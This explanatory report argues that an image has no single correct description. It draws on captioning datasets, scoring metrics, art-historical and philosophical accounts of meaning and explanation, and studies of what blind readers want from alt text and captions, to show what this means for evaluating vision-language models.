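# Why an image has no single correct description, and what this means for evaluating vision-language models

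## How image descriptions are collected and scored

An image description is any text about what an image shows, from a five-word label to a page of prose. People wrote descriptions for catalogues, newspapers and web pages long before computers could. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text or score how well the two match, now write them in great numbers. Since about 2010, researchers have built datasets and automatic scores to compare how well models describe images.

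### What a model does when it describes an image

Most VLMs combine a visual encoder, which turns the picture into numerical features, with a large language model, which writes a reply based on those features and a written request. According to *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025), developers usually train the system first on very large collections of captioned images, to align visual and textual information, and then fine-tune it to follow instructions. The trained model writes its description piece by piece, and each piece depends on the image, the request and the words already written.

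The description a model writes depends on the prompt. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for image descriptions, gives each model several prompts, including "Write a very short caption for the given image" and "Describe this image in detail", and recommends the second as the default. Cheng and colleagues wrote ten prompts for detailed description so that no single wording would bias their comparison. Prompts like these indicate roughly how much to write, but not who will read the description or why.

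Image descriptions have very different readers and uses. Blind and low-vision people rely on replacing descriptions, which stand in for an image they cannot see and are called alt text on the web. Search systems match queries against descriptions because text is easier to index than pixels. Yang and colleagues also list product recommendation in online shops and software agents that record their visual input as text. Developers of image generators need detailed descriptions as training data, a use that *CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists beside retrieval and assistive technology. Newspapers need accompanying captions, which people read next to a visible image and which add names, places and events. Some researchers want descriptions mainly as evidence of perception. *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task* (Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier, 2013) called automatic description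 "possibly the most ambitious test of image understanding", and much of the field's evaluation practice comes from that idea.

### How MS COCO gathered its reference texts

A captioning benchmark is a fixed set of test images with a fixed scoring procedure. Each image usually comes with reference texts, which are human-written descriptions that count as correct answers when scoring a model's output. The best-known benchmark is MS COCO (Microsoft Common Objects in Context). *From Show to Tell*, a 2021 survey, named it the most commonly used captioning dataset, and researchers still describe newer datasets by how they differ from it.

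For *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, to describe photographs from the COCO project. The project had found the photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, by searching for pairs of 80 object categories and for types of scene. A worker saw one photograph, a text box and a short list of instructions, with no surrounding article or album and no information about who had taken the photograph or who would read the description. Five workers described each image. For 5,000 randomly chosen test images, the researchers collected 40 descriptions each, because many automatic metrics agree better with human judgment when they have more reference descriptions to compare with. In total, they collected 1,026,459 captions.

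The workers had seven instructions. They had to "describe all the important parts of the scene", leave out "unimportant details" and write at least eight words. They could not begin with "There is", give people proper names, or guess about the past, the future or what someone in the picture might be saying.

These rules determine much about a description's purpose and reader, although they mention neither. The ban on names excludes news captions and family album captions, whose purpose is often to give the name. The ban on past and future excludes any explanation of why the scene looks as it does. Workers are left to write a single literal sentence for a stranger with no personal interest in the picture. The word "important" is harder to interpret, because each worker had to decide alone to whom something was important and why.

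The researchers who devised this method left out the context on purpose. Chen and colleagues credit Hodosh and colleagues as one of their models, and that earlier group had first looked at captions that already existed online. They examined 100 random examples from a dataset of Flickr photographs that its makers had already filtered for descriptive captions. In 67 of them, the caption gave information that nobody could get from the image itself, such as the names of people or places, and another 23 covered only a small detail or were commentary. Hodosh and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which a cooperative speaker does not tell people what they can already see. To get plain descriptions of visible content, they had to ask strangers to write them, giving them no information beyond the picture. This suited their aim of measuring image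 understanding, but it also means that COCO-style reference texts are a rather unusual kind of writing that people looking at a picture seldom produce unprompted.

van Miltenburg (2020), in *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions*, argues that the missing purpose shows in the data. Workers often speculate about an image although the guidelines forbid it, and he puts this down to the lack of context, since interpreting a picture means filling in what it leaves out. The descriptions also vary widely, partly because nobody told the workers what their texts were for. He passes on a colleague's observation that workers on the German part of a related dataset went to online forums to discuss what the task was meant to achieve.

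*Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (Gurari, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) kept COCO's basic interface and eight-word minimum but specified a reader, asking annotators to describe everything "that may be important to a person who is blind". The captions average 13.0 words, against 11.3 for COCO, and contain more nouns, adjectives and spatial words. The added instruction may not explain the whole difference, because the images differ too. Blind people took them to learn about their surroundings, and 63% contain text.

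### Three ways of scoring

*Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) covers 314 papers and counts 71 automatic metrics and five kinds of human evaluation. For this report, the methods fall into three families.

Reference-based metrics compare the model's text with the reference texts, most often by counting shared words and phrases. Common examples are BLEU, which was borrowed from machine translation, and CIDEr, which gives extra weight to words that are rare across the dataset. Referenceless metrics need no human text for the image and instead estimate how well the description fits the picture. *CLIPScore* (2021) does this with a model pretrained on 400 million image–caption pairs from the web. A third family of methods relies on judges to rate a description or choose the better of two. The judge may be a person or a judge model, which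 is a language or vision-language model prompted or trained to grade. Some recent benchmarks instead have a language model answer questions about the image from the description alone.

Berger and colleagues found that, despite this range, most papers use only five metrics (BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE), all reference-based, although other metrics have become more common in recent years. All the papers they examined from 2010 to 2014 included some human evaluation. The share began to fall in 2015, the year after MS COCO appeared, and overall only 94 of the 314 papers included any.

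A leaderboard reduces each model's results to one number. For MS COCO, a research team runs its system on the test images and uploads the output to an evaluation server, which keeps the test references private so that nobody can tune a system to them. Most metrics score each description and then average over the images. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) states that the CLIPScore for a whole dataset is the mean over all image-caption pairs. BLEU instead pools the word counts from all the images before computing a single score. Benchmarks that use judges also add up results image by image. CapArena-Auto, an automated benchmark released by Cheng and colleagues, gives a model one point for each win against a baseline model's description, subtracts one for each loss, and sums the points over 600 images.

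Averaging scores across images assumes that every image poses the same task. Suppose one system scores 0.9 on product photographs and 0.5 on news photographs, while another scores 0.7 on both. With equal numbers of each kind, both systems average 0.7, but the first would suit a shop better and the second a newspaper.

A caption's score also depends on how many reference captions it is compared with. Chen and colleagues collected one extra human caption for each test image and scored it as if a machine had written it. On the strictest version of BLEU, which counts matching runs of up to four words, people scored 0.217 against five references and 0.471 against forty. The human writing was of the same kind in both cases, but more texts counted as correct in the second. Machines can even score higher than people. In the COCO results reported in the survey *Automatic Description Generation from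 Images* (2016), some systems did so on automatic measures, but none did when people judged the descriptions. A likely reason is that a system trained on thousands of similar captions learns the most usual sentence for a scene, while any one person may phrase the same content in an unusual way. Chen and colleagues also warned that people may find two very different captions equally good.

### From one sentence to a paragraph

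MS COCO dates from a time when a correct sentence was an achievement. Modern VLMs write a paragraph by default, and dataset builders have followed them. Onoe, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *DOCCI*, compared their own collection of long descriptions with earlier ones:

| Dataset | Images | Average words per description | Average sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 123,287 | 11.3 | 1.0 |
| Localized Narratives | 848,749 | 41.0 | 2.6 |
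| Stanford Visual Paragraphs | 19,561 | 68.5 | 6.3 |
| DOCCI | 14,847 | 135.9 | 7.1 |
| DCI (Densely Captioned Images) | 8,012 | 144.7 | 10.1 |

In pilot studies, even expert annotators found it tiring to write descriptions of this length from scratch, so Onoe and colleagues split the work into three stages: short notes on each object, then a coherent draft, then a round of added detail. They wanted each description to give the important information early, as a newspaper article does, and to be precise enough to distinguish its photograph from very similar ones. They set these rules because they wanted to test image generators as well as models that describe images, and a generator needs details such as which way a cat is facing.

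Older metrics are poorly suited to paragraph-length descriptions. Huang and colleagues point out that a picture has a vast number of acceptable descriptions of this length, and two good ones may share few phrases. Short COCO references also offer little to compare a paragraph with, as *ReflectCAP* (2026) notes. In *PoSh*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) add that CLIPScore may cut off a long text because its model accepts only a limited length. They also observe that the standard metrics date from a time when models often misidentified objects. Current models more often attach the right detail to the wrong thing, for example by saying that the central figure in a painting is pouring water when the man beside him is doing it. Such an error barely changes a score based on matching words. When Cheng and colleagues compared metrics with more than 6,000 human votes on pairs of detailed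 descriptions, the model rankings produced by CIDEr and CLIPScore correlated negatively with the human ranking.

A single score also doesn't show where a long description goes wrong. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split human reference descriptions of 198 images into small checkable claims and compared each quarter of six models' descriptions with them. The models contradicted the reference most often in the middle of their descriptions, where they add finer detail. The share of sentences that matched no claim rose from about 10% in the first quarter to 28% in the last. Many of these sentences are filler about a pleasant atmosphere, but some give correct details that the reference writer left out. Some apparent model failures may therefore be differences in which details were included.

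Human judges also disagree about how good a description is. Cheng and colleagues first asked annotators to rate descriptions from 1 to 5, but dropped the scale because most descriptions covered the main content and the ratings were inconsistent. They then had annotators choose the better of two descriptions, following written guidelines on precision and informativeness. Agreement between annotators on 400 pairs was 0.782. The researchers attributed the remaining disagreement to subjective views of which aspects of the image deserved emphasis, rather than to error. The annotators were all graduate students in language processing who had trained together on the same guidelines, and a more mixed group would presumably have disagreed more.

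Berger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a picture of toy figures in front of a pyramid and three valid captions that share no content words. They suggest that "Lego figures in the middle of the desert" might suit the toy company's Instagram account, while "A pyramid with statues of ancient kings" would go better in a travel guide. The photograph alone gives no reason to prefer either. Luo's *Goal-Driven Text Descriptions for Images* (2021) describes a related task that avoids this problem: producing a referring expression, a phrase that picks out one object in a picture, such as "person in yellow". The phrase succeeds if the listener finds the right object. Generic image description has no such natural test because the listener's goal is unspecified.

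## Why an image does not settle its own description or explanation

In the survey by Berger and colleagues, the photograph of toy figures in front of a pyramid has a third valid caption besides the ones about Lego and ancient kings: "Some people and a dog in front of an old monument". The three captions seem to describe the same figures as toys, statues and people. Only the third caption includes a dog, and only the Lego caption includes the desert, but all three are true of the photograph.

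The general argument against a single correct description has four steps:

1. Many different texts are true of any one image.
2. Their truth does not determine which facts a writer should mention, in how much detail, under which names, or at which level of interpretation.
3. Writers make those choices by considering what the text is for and who will read it.
4. Therefore no description is the correct one by virtue of the image alone.

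Few people would dispute that many texts are true of an image, since adding or leaving out a true detail gives another true text. The pyramid captions illustrate the choices in step 2. Two of them omit the dog, one uses "old monument" instead of "pyramid", and one identifies the figures as kings. The argument depends mostly on step 3, because someone could accept that truth doesn't settle these choices and still hold that the image settles them in some other way, for example by making one object large, central and brightly lit.

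Two people who see everything in a photograph correctly can still write different texts about it, and a VLM with perfect vision would also have to choose what to write. Researchers now commonly define captioning as describing the visual content of an image, but Berger and colleagues object that this definition leaves open which content to describe and what kind of description to write.

### How specific a description should be

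The level of detail is the easiest of a writer's choices to define exactly. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) call a description more specific when it is true of fewer possible images. "Small red chair" is more specific than "red chair" because it excludes pictures of large red chairs, and "an albacore" is more specific than "a fish" because it excludes pictures of other fish.

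This comparison works only when every image that fits one text also fits the other. The caption about Lego figures in the desert and the caption about people and a dog each fit some images that the other does not, so neither is more specific. Kapur and colleagues compare such texts by measuring how well each one picks out the target image from a contrast set, a collection of alternative images. The result depends on the collection. In the catalogue of a shop that sells only red chairs, "red chair" fits every product, while "small chair" may fit only one. Among holiday photographs of gardens, "red chair" may be enough to pick out the target. The photograph of the chair is the same in both cases, and nothing in it determines which collection matters.

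More specificity is not always better, either. Kapur and colleagues point out that a text could list every visible object and become unreadable. Too little detail leaves readers unable to make the distinctions they need, and too much takes up their time and can suggest that an incidental detail matters. (Length is a poor guide here, as the same researchers found by experiment.)

Grice's maxims, which Luo applies to image descriptions, help show the limits of checking a text against an image. Under these maxims, a cooperative speaker is truthful, relevant and clear, and gives as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, but no more. Someone who has only the image and the text can check whether the text is truthful. To judge whether it is relevant or gives the right amount of information, they must also know the purpose of the exchange, and clarity depends on the reader.

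Current models tend to describe the type of thing shown rather than the particular object. In *Polytropos*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected descriptions of 374 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty, 1,870 from five VLMs and 230 from curators, and generated an image from each description. Between 54.55% and 59.09% of these reconstructions passed as the recorded culture, compared with 52.14% of the original photographs, but only 0.49% matched the specific object. Some of that loss may come from the image generator rather than the descriptions. Whether the rest is a fault depends on the use. Such descriptions would be useless to a cataloguer who must tell one vase from another, but they might satisfy a visitor who wants to know roughly what sort of vase is in the case.

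### Describing an image in answer to a question

*Pragmatic Issue-Sensitive Image Captioning* (Nie, Cohn-Gordon and Potts, 2020) gives an exact model of how a question can determine what a caption should include. Its motivating example is a newspaper photograph of an athlete. A caption that mentions the player's ethnicity could be appropriate in an article about diversity in sport, but in a report on the match it would suggest that the newspaper thought ethnicity was relevant.

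"Pragmatic Issue-Sensitive Image Captioning" represents a question, which it calls an issue, as a division of a set of images into groups, with each image in exactly one group. Two images are in the same group when the question has the same answer for both. The captioning system receives a target image and a grouping. A good caption is true of the target and tells the reader which group the target is in.

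In a small example close to one of theirs, four images each show a single square. The square is small and red in A, large and red in B, small and blue in C, and large and blue in D. The target is A. The question "What colour is it?" groups A with B and C with D, while "What size is it?" groups A with C and B with D.

| Caption for image A | Images it is true of | Answers "What colour?" | Answers "What size?" |
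|---|---|---|---|
| a square | A, B, C, D | no | no |
| a red square | A, B | yes | no |
| a small square | A, C | no | yes |
| a small red square | A | yes, but adds the size | yes, but adds the colour |

All four captions are true of A. "A red square" and "a small square" each fit two of the four images, so they are equally specific by that count, but each is useful for only one of the questions.

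The model turns this into a calculation. It begins with an ordinary captioning system, which gives a probability S(w | i) to each caption w for an image i. From this it works out which image a listener would have in mind after hearing the caption, on the assumption that every image was equally likely beforehand:

L(i | w) = S(w | i) / Σⱼ S(w | j), where j runs over all the images.

A caption's score for a question is the logarithm of the total probability that the listener gives to images in the target's group:

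U(w) = log Σⱼ L(j | w), where j runs only over the target's group.

Suppose the captioning system gives equal probability to the four true captions of each image. After "a red square", the listener splits the probability evenly between A and B. Both are in the target's colour group, so the total is 1 and the score is log 1 = 0, the highest possible. After "a small square", the listener splits the probability evenly between A and C. Only A is in the target's colour group, so the score is log 0.5, or about −0.69. For the question about size, "a small square" scores 0 and "a red square" scores about −0.69.

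"A small red square" also scores 0 on both questions, so this formula alone cannot favour "a red square" when the question is about colour. Nie and colleagues therefore add a term, the entropy, that measures how evenly the listener's probability is spread over the target's group. For the colour question, the entropy is 0.69 for "a red square" and 0 for "a small red square", so the model prefers the shorter caption. The added term works much like Grice's rule against saying more than necessary. It can also help prevent errors, because captions that were too specific often included a property of another image in the group, as if the system had described A as "a large red square".

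The researchers tested the model on 11,788 photographs of North American birds, already described in detail by ornithological attributes such as wing colour and bill length. In the human evaluation, 105 participants saw a question and a caption without the photograph, and chose an answer or said that the caption gave none. They could answer the question from 20.9% of the unmodified system's captions and 44.0% of the question-sensitive system's captions. An intermediate version, which tried to distinguish each image from all the others without using a question, reached only 24.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference from the unmodified system. So a caption can become more distinctive without becoming much more useful to someone with a particular question.

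Human captions reached 33.3%. The people who wrote them had seen the bird but no question, so two times in three they left out the fact a participant needed. This is perhaps the clearest experimental support for step 3 of the argument. More than half of the model's captions still gave no usable answer, and it scored only 16.6% on an automatic measure of how well captions kept to the question. For everyday photographs, Nie and colleagues grouped images by people's answers to written questions. There, a question about a toilet could produce a caption that also mentioned the tub.

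### Levels of meaning in a picture

Some questions about images, such as "What does this painting mean?" and "Why is this cartoon funny?", call for an explanation and do not obviously sort images into groups. To answer them, a writer must also choose how far to go beyond what is visible.

In *Meaning in the Visual Arts*, the art historian Erwin Panofsky gives the example of an acquaintance who lifts his hat in the street. Anyone can see a man raising a hat, and perhaps sense his mood. Recognising the gesture as a polite greeting requires knowing a Western custom, which Panofsky traces to medieval soldiers taking off their helmets to show peaceful intentions. An observer with more experience might treat the gesture as a small piece of evidence about the man's period, class and education.

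Panofsky then applies the same division to art. Describing Leonardo's fresco as thirteen men around a dinner table is pre-iconographical description. Identifying the scene as the Last Supper is iconographical analysis, which takes knowledge of the Gospels. Treating the fresco as evidence of Leonardo's personality, or of the Italian High Renaissance, is iconological interpretation. A writer could write truthfully about the fresco at any of these levels, and looking harder at it would not reveal which one a reader wants.

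Even listing what is visible in a picture takes some knowledge from outside it. In Rogier van der Weyden's painting of the Three Magi, a small child hovers in the sky, and viewers are right to see an apparition because nothing holds him up. In a miniature from around the year 1000, a city also hangs in empty space, but it is the real city of Nain, not an apparition, because painters of that period used empty space as an abstract background. "A city floats in the air" would therefore be a wrong description of the miniature, even though it matches the shapes on the page.

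Most image datasets stay near the bottom of this scale. *Iconographic Image Captioning for Artworks* (2021) places captions of ordinary photographs at the first level, which is of little interest for paintings, while *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) finds that such datasets typically cover the first two levels. The boundaries between levels are open to dispute. According to *Modelling Art Interpretation and Meaning* (2021), the art historians Van Straten and Wittkower split Panofsky's top level in two to separate meanings the artist intended from unintended ones. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses five levels to grade models, from visual perception to philosophical aesthetics.

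A painting by the seventeenth-century Venetian Francesco Maffei shows how the levels depend on one another. A young woman holds a sword in her left hand and, in her right, a dish with a man's severed head on it. An earlier publication had identified her as Salome with the head of John the Baptist. In the Bible, Salome receives the head on a dish, but she does not behead anyone. Judith beheads Holofernes herself, which accounts for the sword, but she puts his head in a sack. Panofsky looked at other pictures and found several sixteenth-century paintings of Judith with a dish but none of Salome with a sword, so he concluded that Maffei had painted Judith.

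Someone who relied only on the dish would have chosen Salome. *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models* (2025), a case study of three models on 38 artworks, found a similar weakness. The models based deeper interpretations on the conventional meaning of single objects or stylistic devices, and they failed on symbolist paintings, where an interpretation has to make sense of the whole picture.

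### Explanations as answers to questions

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. The question is determined by its topic (the fact to be explained), its contrast class (the alternatives to that fact), and its relevance relation (the kind of reason the questioner wants). Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may mean "rather than a pear", and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. If they mean "rather than refuse it", the answer has to concern Adam's motives. The answer also depends on the relevance relation. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want the cause, which is that the heart pumps it, or the purpose, which is to bring oxygen to the tissues.

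The right answer to a question about Maffei's painting also depends on what the asker wants explained. If someone asks why the woman holds a sword and wants to know about the story, the answer is that she has just used it on Holofernes. If they want to know about painters' habits, the answer is that the sword was an established mark of honour for Judith, as it was for martyrs and the figure of Justice. People who ask why the head is on a dish usually want to know why it isn't in the sack that the Bible mentions. Panofsky answers that the head of John the Baptist on a dish had become a popular devotional image by itself, so painters could borrow the dish for another story.

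The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* reports an objection by Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon that this theory counts too many answers as explanations. If the relevance relation has no restrictions, a questioner could choose "astral influence", and the positions of the stars would then explain when a person died. A defender of van Fraassen can reply that the context includes accepted background knowledge, and that modern science rules out astral influence. The entry adds that traditional theories can also accept that people's interests determine which fact they want explained, and against which alternatives. The disputed claim is that interests also determine whether an answer explains that fact. Evaluating explanations of images requires only the first of these claims.

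### How researchers scored explanations of cartoons

Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark built from 14 years of these contests. One cartoon shows oversized mugs, and its winning caption was "Can you please pass the cow?" The size of the mugs is visible in the image, but explaining the joke also takes the everyday knowledge that people put milk in coffee, and the inference that a mug that size might need a whole cow's worth.

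That explains why the caption suits this drawing rather than another, but not why it did better than "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous", a losing entry that also suits giant mugs. Hessel and colleagues have a separate task for each contrast. In one, a model picks the caption that belongs to a cartoon from five options, four of them written for other cartoons. In the other, it chooses between a finalist and a weaker entry for the same cartoon. An explanation that is complete for the first comparison may be irrelevant to the second.

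For the explanation task, the researchers chose one intended reader, a friend who did not yet get the joke. One of them wrote nearly all of the 651 reference explanations, about 60 words each, and skipped jokes that the writer did not understand. The models received written descriptions of the cartoons instead of the drawings, so the task mainly tested reasoning. For each of 130 test cartoons, three crowd workers read an unlabeled human explanation and an unlabeled machine one and chose the one they preferred.

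The human explanation won 68% of the comparisons with the May 2023 version of GPT-4, then the strongest model tested. All three workers chose the human text for 39 cartoons, and for most of these GPT-4 had made a real mistake. In one, two cave dwellers in a hole look at a man in a cave, and the caption reads "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture." GPT-4's explanation treated the hole as the modern architecture, but the joke is about the cave. All three workers preferred GPT-4's text for eight other cartoons. The human explanation was slightly inaccurate for three of these, and for the other five both texts gave the same idea in different styles. A test that treated the human text as the only right answer would have counted those five against GPT-4.

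The 68% figure is less reliable than it looks. Agreement among the workers on this comparison was only 20.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect, against 86.4 when they compared GPT-4 with the older GPT-3. Hessel and colleagues also note that a single author wrote most of the references and that nobody had measured how much people differ when they explain the same joke. *Humor in Pixels* (2025) found a similar preference for human explanations of online comics over GPT-4o's, in 48 of 70 cases. The machine explanations often relied on a stock account of absurdity or unexpectedness, which is true of many jokes and gives little information about any particular one, much as "a square" is true of all four images in the example above.

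### What limits the range of correct answers

Some descriptions of an image are false, whatever the purpose of the text. In Panofsky's example, a figure looks like St Bartholomew because he holds a knife, but if the knife is really a corkscrew, the figure is not St Bartholomew. The reading of the hole as modern architecture is wrong in the same way. This is compatible with the argument that an image does not settle its own description, because that argument concerns the choice among true texts, where a text's purpose can make a true detail irrelevant.

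The evidence that a text is false may lie outside the picture. Nobody could have ruled out Salome as the subject of Maffei's painting by looking at the painting alone. Whether a description counts as false also depends partly on convention. The caption "some people" is false of a picture of plastic toys if it means living human beings, but it is a normal way to describe what the toys represent. Evaluators have to decide which sense they will accept before marking the caption as an error.

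Almost everyone names certain things in a photograph, such as the people and animals and what they are doing. When Luo had people name the most important things in an image, mean agreement was 70% for the first thing they named and about 37% for the third. This agreement is the best reason to think that images themselves guide description, and that view is partly right, because a general description that leaves out the main person is usually a bad one.

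But the people in Luo's study were all answering the same question with no special purpose, so their agreement may reflect interests that most people share by default. Someone selling the sofa in a family photograph can reasonably describe the sofa and ignore the child sitting on it. People who agree on what to mention may also disagree about what to call it. Everyone might mention the figures in front of the pyramid, but some might call them toys and others kings or people. The details everyone mentions may fill most of a one-sentence COCO caption, but they make up much less of a paragraph-length description.

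For any given purpose and reader, some texts are wrong, some omit something essential, and several of the rest may be equally good. The scoring method in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) allows for this. For about 300 captioned cartoons, the researchers wrote one to three short elements that any correct explanation must include, and left the wording free. In one cartoon, a politician tells an audience of woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." An explanation has to mention that people insult politicians by calling them weasels and that the caption puns on the animal. A former chief cartoon editor of *The New Yorker* checked 30 of the elements and found them all fair. OpenAI's o3 included 87.5% of the required elements, according to a grading model that was somewhat lenient.

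The elements suit a reader who wants to understand the joke. A cartoonist who wanted to know why the caption beat its rivals would need a different list. Expected answers can also be narrower than the range of reasonable ones. In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (2026), a benchmark on the figurative meaning of memes, models sometimes contradicted the official label, for instance on whether a meme was sarcastic, but still gave explanations that both human annotators accepted. Overall, though, the annotators were less favorable. For most models, correctness was the criterion they rated lowest, and three of the eight models averaged below 2 on it.

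## The purpose of the text and the page it appears on

The purpose of a text about an image depends first on whether its reader can see the image. A text that replaces the image has to supply what the image would have contributed to the page, while a text that accompanies it has to add something the image does not show. Kreiss, Fang and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two purposes this way in *Concadia*, calling the first kind of text a "description" and the second a "caption". They point out that AI researchers often use "captioning" for both.

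One example is a photograph in Wikipedia's article on bananas. The alt text, which a screen reader reads aloud, is "Grocery store photo of several bunches of bananas". The caption below the image is "Cavendish bananas are the main commercial banana cultivars sold in the world market." Neither text can replace the other, because sighted readers would learn nothing from the alt text that they couldn't see for themselves, and a blind reader who heard only the caption would not know that the photograph shows bananas in a grocery store.

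The definition does not assign particular facts to either kind of text, so a name, for example, can belong in both. Earlier research with BLV readers suggests that a replacing description of politicians in a news photograph should name them as well as describe the scene. Wikipedia's editors often put the name only in the caption. One caption identifies an Egyptian painting as the goddess Hathor emerging "from a hill representing the Theban necropolis", while the painting's alt text is "painting of a cow whose head protrudes from a hill". In Panofsky's terms, the alt text is a pre-iconographical description and the caption adds iconography. Blind readers of that page can also hear the caption, so they lose little. If someone copied the image and its alt text to a page without the caption, blind readers there would not learn that the cow is Hathor.

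By this definition, the "captions" in MS COCO are descriptions that replace the image, because the workers wrote down only what they could see. Datasets of news photographs mostly contain captions that accompany the image. A model that learns from COCO and then has to caption news photographs therefore faces a different task as well as different pictures.

### Captions and alt text on Wikipedia

Kreiss, Fang and colleagues estimated from 10,000 random articles that about 91% of the images on English Wikipedia have a caption, but only 6% have alt text. Some of that alt text is just the words "alt text" or "Image". Captions could replace the missing alt text if the two kinds of text were similar enough.

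To compare captions with alt text, the researchers collected 96,918 images from 41,143 articles, each image with a caption, a usable alt text and a nearby paragraph of the article. An image's caption and alt text were more alike in meaning than randomly paired texts, but a simple classifier could still tell captions from alt text 79.3% of the time. Alt text contained more adjectives and common nouns, and its most frequent word pairs included "white shirt" and "dark hair". Captions contained more proper names, such as "San Francisco" and "Tour de France".

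They also trained three models to write both kinds of text and used CIDEr to score the output against what the editors wrote. One model scored 0.21 for alt text and 0.10 for captions from the image alone, and 0.23 and 0.15 when it also received the nearby paragraph. The paragraph improved captions more than alt text, as one would expect if editors write captions to connect an image to the text around it. Paragraphs from other articles did not help, so the gain came from the content of the right paragraph.

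The researchers then showed participants one of 300 images beside one of four texts: the editor's alt text, the editor's caption, or a machine-written version of either. Participants used one slider to rate how much the text would help someone imagine the picture, and another to rate how much they had learned from the text that they couldn't have learned from the image. The analysis covers 277 participants.

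As the researchers had predicted before collecting the data, the editors' alt text received higher ratings on the first question and their captions received higher ratings on the second. Which text was better therefore depended on the question, although the image and both texts stayed the same. The machine-written texts followed the same pattern. Participants even found a machine-written alt text more useful for imagining the picture than the human-written caption, although the researchers had deliberately used the weakest of their three models. The caption was fluent and accurate, but it did worse because it had been written for a different purpose.

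Two features of the study limit that last result. Participants could skip the sliders when a text seemed unrelated to its image, which happened more often with machine-written texts, so the ratings probably leave out the model's worst failures. Participants could also see the image when they judged how well the text would help someone imagine it, so their answers are guesses about readers who cannot see it.

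### One photograph in two articles

Even among descriptions meant to replace an image, the best text can change from page to page. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a photograph of a park that has a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture on a pedestal in the foreground. For Wikipedia's article on gazebos, "A freestanding, open, hexagonal gazebo with a dome-like roof" is a good description. In the article on sculpture, the same description is still true but unhelpful, because it omits the sculpture. The article, much like the question in Nie and colleagues' model of captioning, determines which facts about the photograph the reader needs.

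Their experiment tested how much context matters to readers. The researchers placed each of 18 images in three Wikipedia articles, drawn from a set of 17, making 54 image-article pairings. A photograph of a church, for example, appeared in the articles on building materials, roofs and the Christian cross. Crowd workers then described the images for readers who could not see them. The workers could read the start of the article but had no instructions about what to include. Once they had written a description, it replaced the image on the page so that they could check how it read. They wrote 272 descriptions, about five for each pairing, averaging 24.9 words.

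Next, 59 sighted participants rated descriptions in their articles, first without the image and again after seeing it. The researchers selected the 68 descriptions with the most ratings and gave them to 16 BLV participants, all but one of whom were totally blind, nearly blind or able to perceive only light. Four of these participants rated each description on five-point scales for:

- how good it seemed overall
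- how well it helped them imagine the image
- how well it captured relevant information
- how much irrelevant information it added
- how well the image fitted the article

The researchers reasoned that if context made no difference, imaginability alone should predict the overall rating. They tested this with a regression, which estimates the effect of each rating while holding the others constant. For the BLV participants, the coefficient was 0.42 for imaginability and 0.44 for relevance, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.05. The ratings were on a common scale, so relevance to the article mattered about as much as being able to picture the image. Two descriptions that help a reader imagine the park equally well can therefore differ in quality because one contains more of what the article's reader needs. The result was the same for sighted participants. CLIPScore did not correlate significantly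 with any of the ratings.

Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues found that sighted and blind or low-vision (BLV) participants broadly agreed about individual descriptions. Their overall ratings had a correlation of about 0.5, and it made little difference whether the sighted participants had seen the image. However, BLV participants tended to give longer descriptions higher overall ratings, and length alone explained about 15% of the variation in their ratings. Sighted participants' ratings showed no such relationship. Many guidelines recommend keeping alt text short, but the people who write the guidelines and the alt text are mostly sighted, so their intuitions about length may be a poor guide to what blind readers want.

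The study had only 16 BLV participants and 68 descriptions, and every page came from one website. The articles also made sense without their images. Context might have a stronger or different effect on pages whose text depends on the image, such as instructions that refer to a diagram. Each participant gave all the ratings for a description together, so someone who liked a description may have rated it higher on every scale, including relevance.

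Participants also rated each description in the article it was written for. The experiment shows that readers value relevance to the page, but it did not directly measure how much lower the gazebo description would be rated in the article on sculpture. A researcher could test this with the same materials by swapping descriptions between articles.

### What readers want on different kinds of page

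People also encounter images outside encyclopedia articles. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020), in *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, interviewed 28 BLV people about images in seven kinds of source, including news sites and e-books. Participants opened sites on their own phones and talked through the images they found. The title comes from a participant's complaint about Facebook's automatic descriptions. Hearing only "person, shoes, and trees", she wondered whether the person was naked, or was standing on top of a tree.

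| Where the image appears | Examples of what participants wanted to know |
|---|---|
| News | Why the editors chose this picture, who is in it, what they are doing, what a protest sign says |
| Social networks | Who is there, their facial expressions, why someone posted the picture |
| Online shops | Colour, cut, material and fit of clothes; scratches or dents on an item |
| Employers' websites | Whether the staff look happy, how diverse they are, what the workplace is like |
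| Dating sites | Hair, body type, tattoos, where the photograph was taken |
| Documents and slides | Whether the image matters or is only decoration; in a biology document, the atoms and bonds of a molecule |

For e-books and other digital publications, many participants gave the same answer as for documents. Across all seven sources, they wanted to know about any text in the image, the people present and the names of objects. Some details mattered for only one kind of source, such as tattoos on dating sites and damage in online shops. On dating sites, participants wanted a description of the photograph as it was, but on news sites, on social networks and in documents, they expected the surrounding text to influence what the description included.

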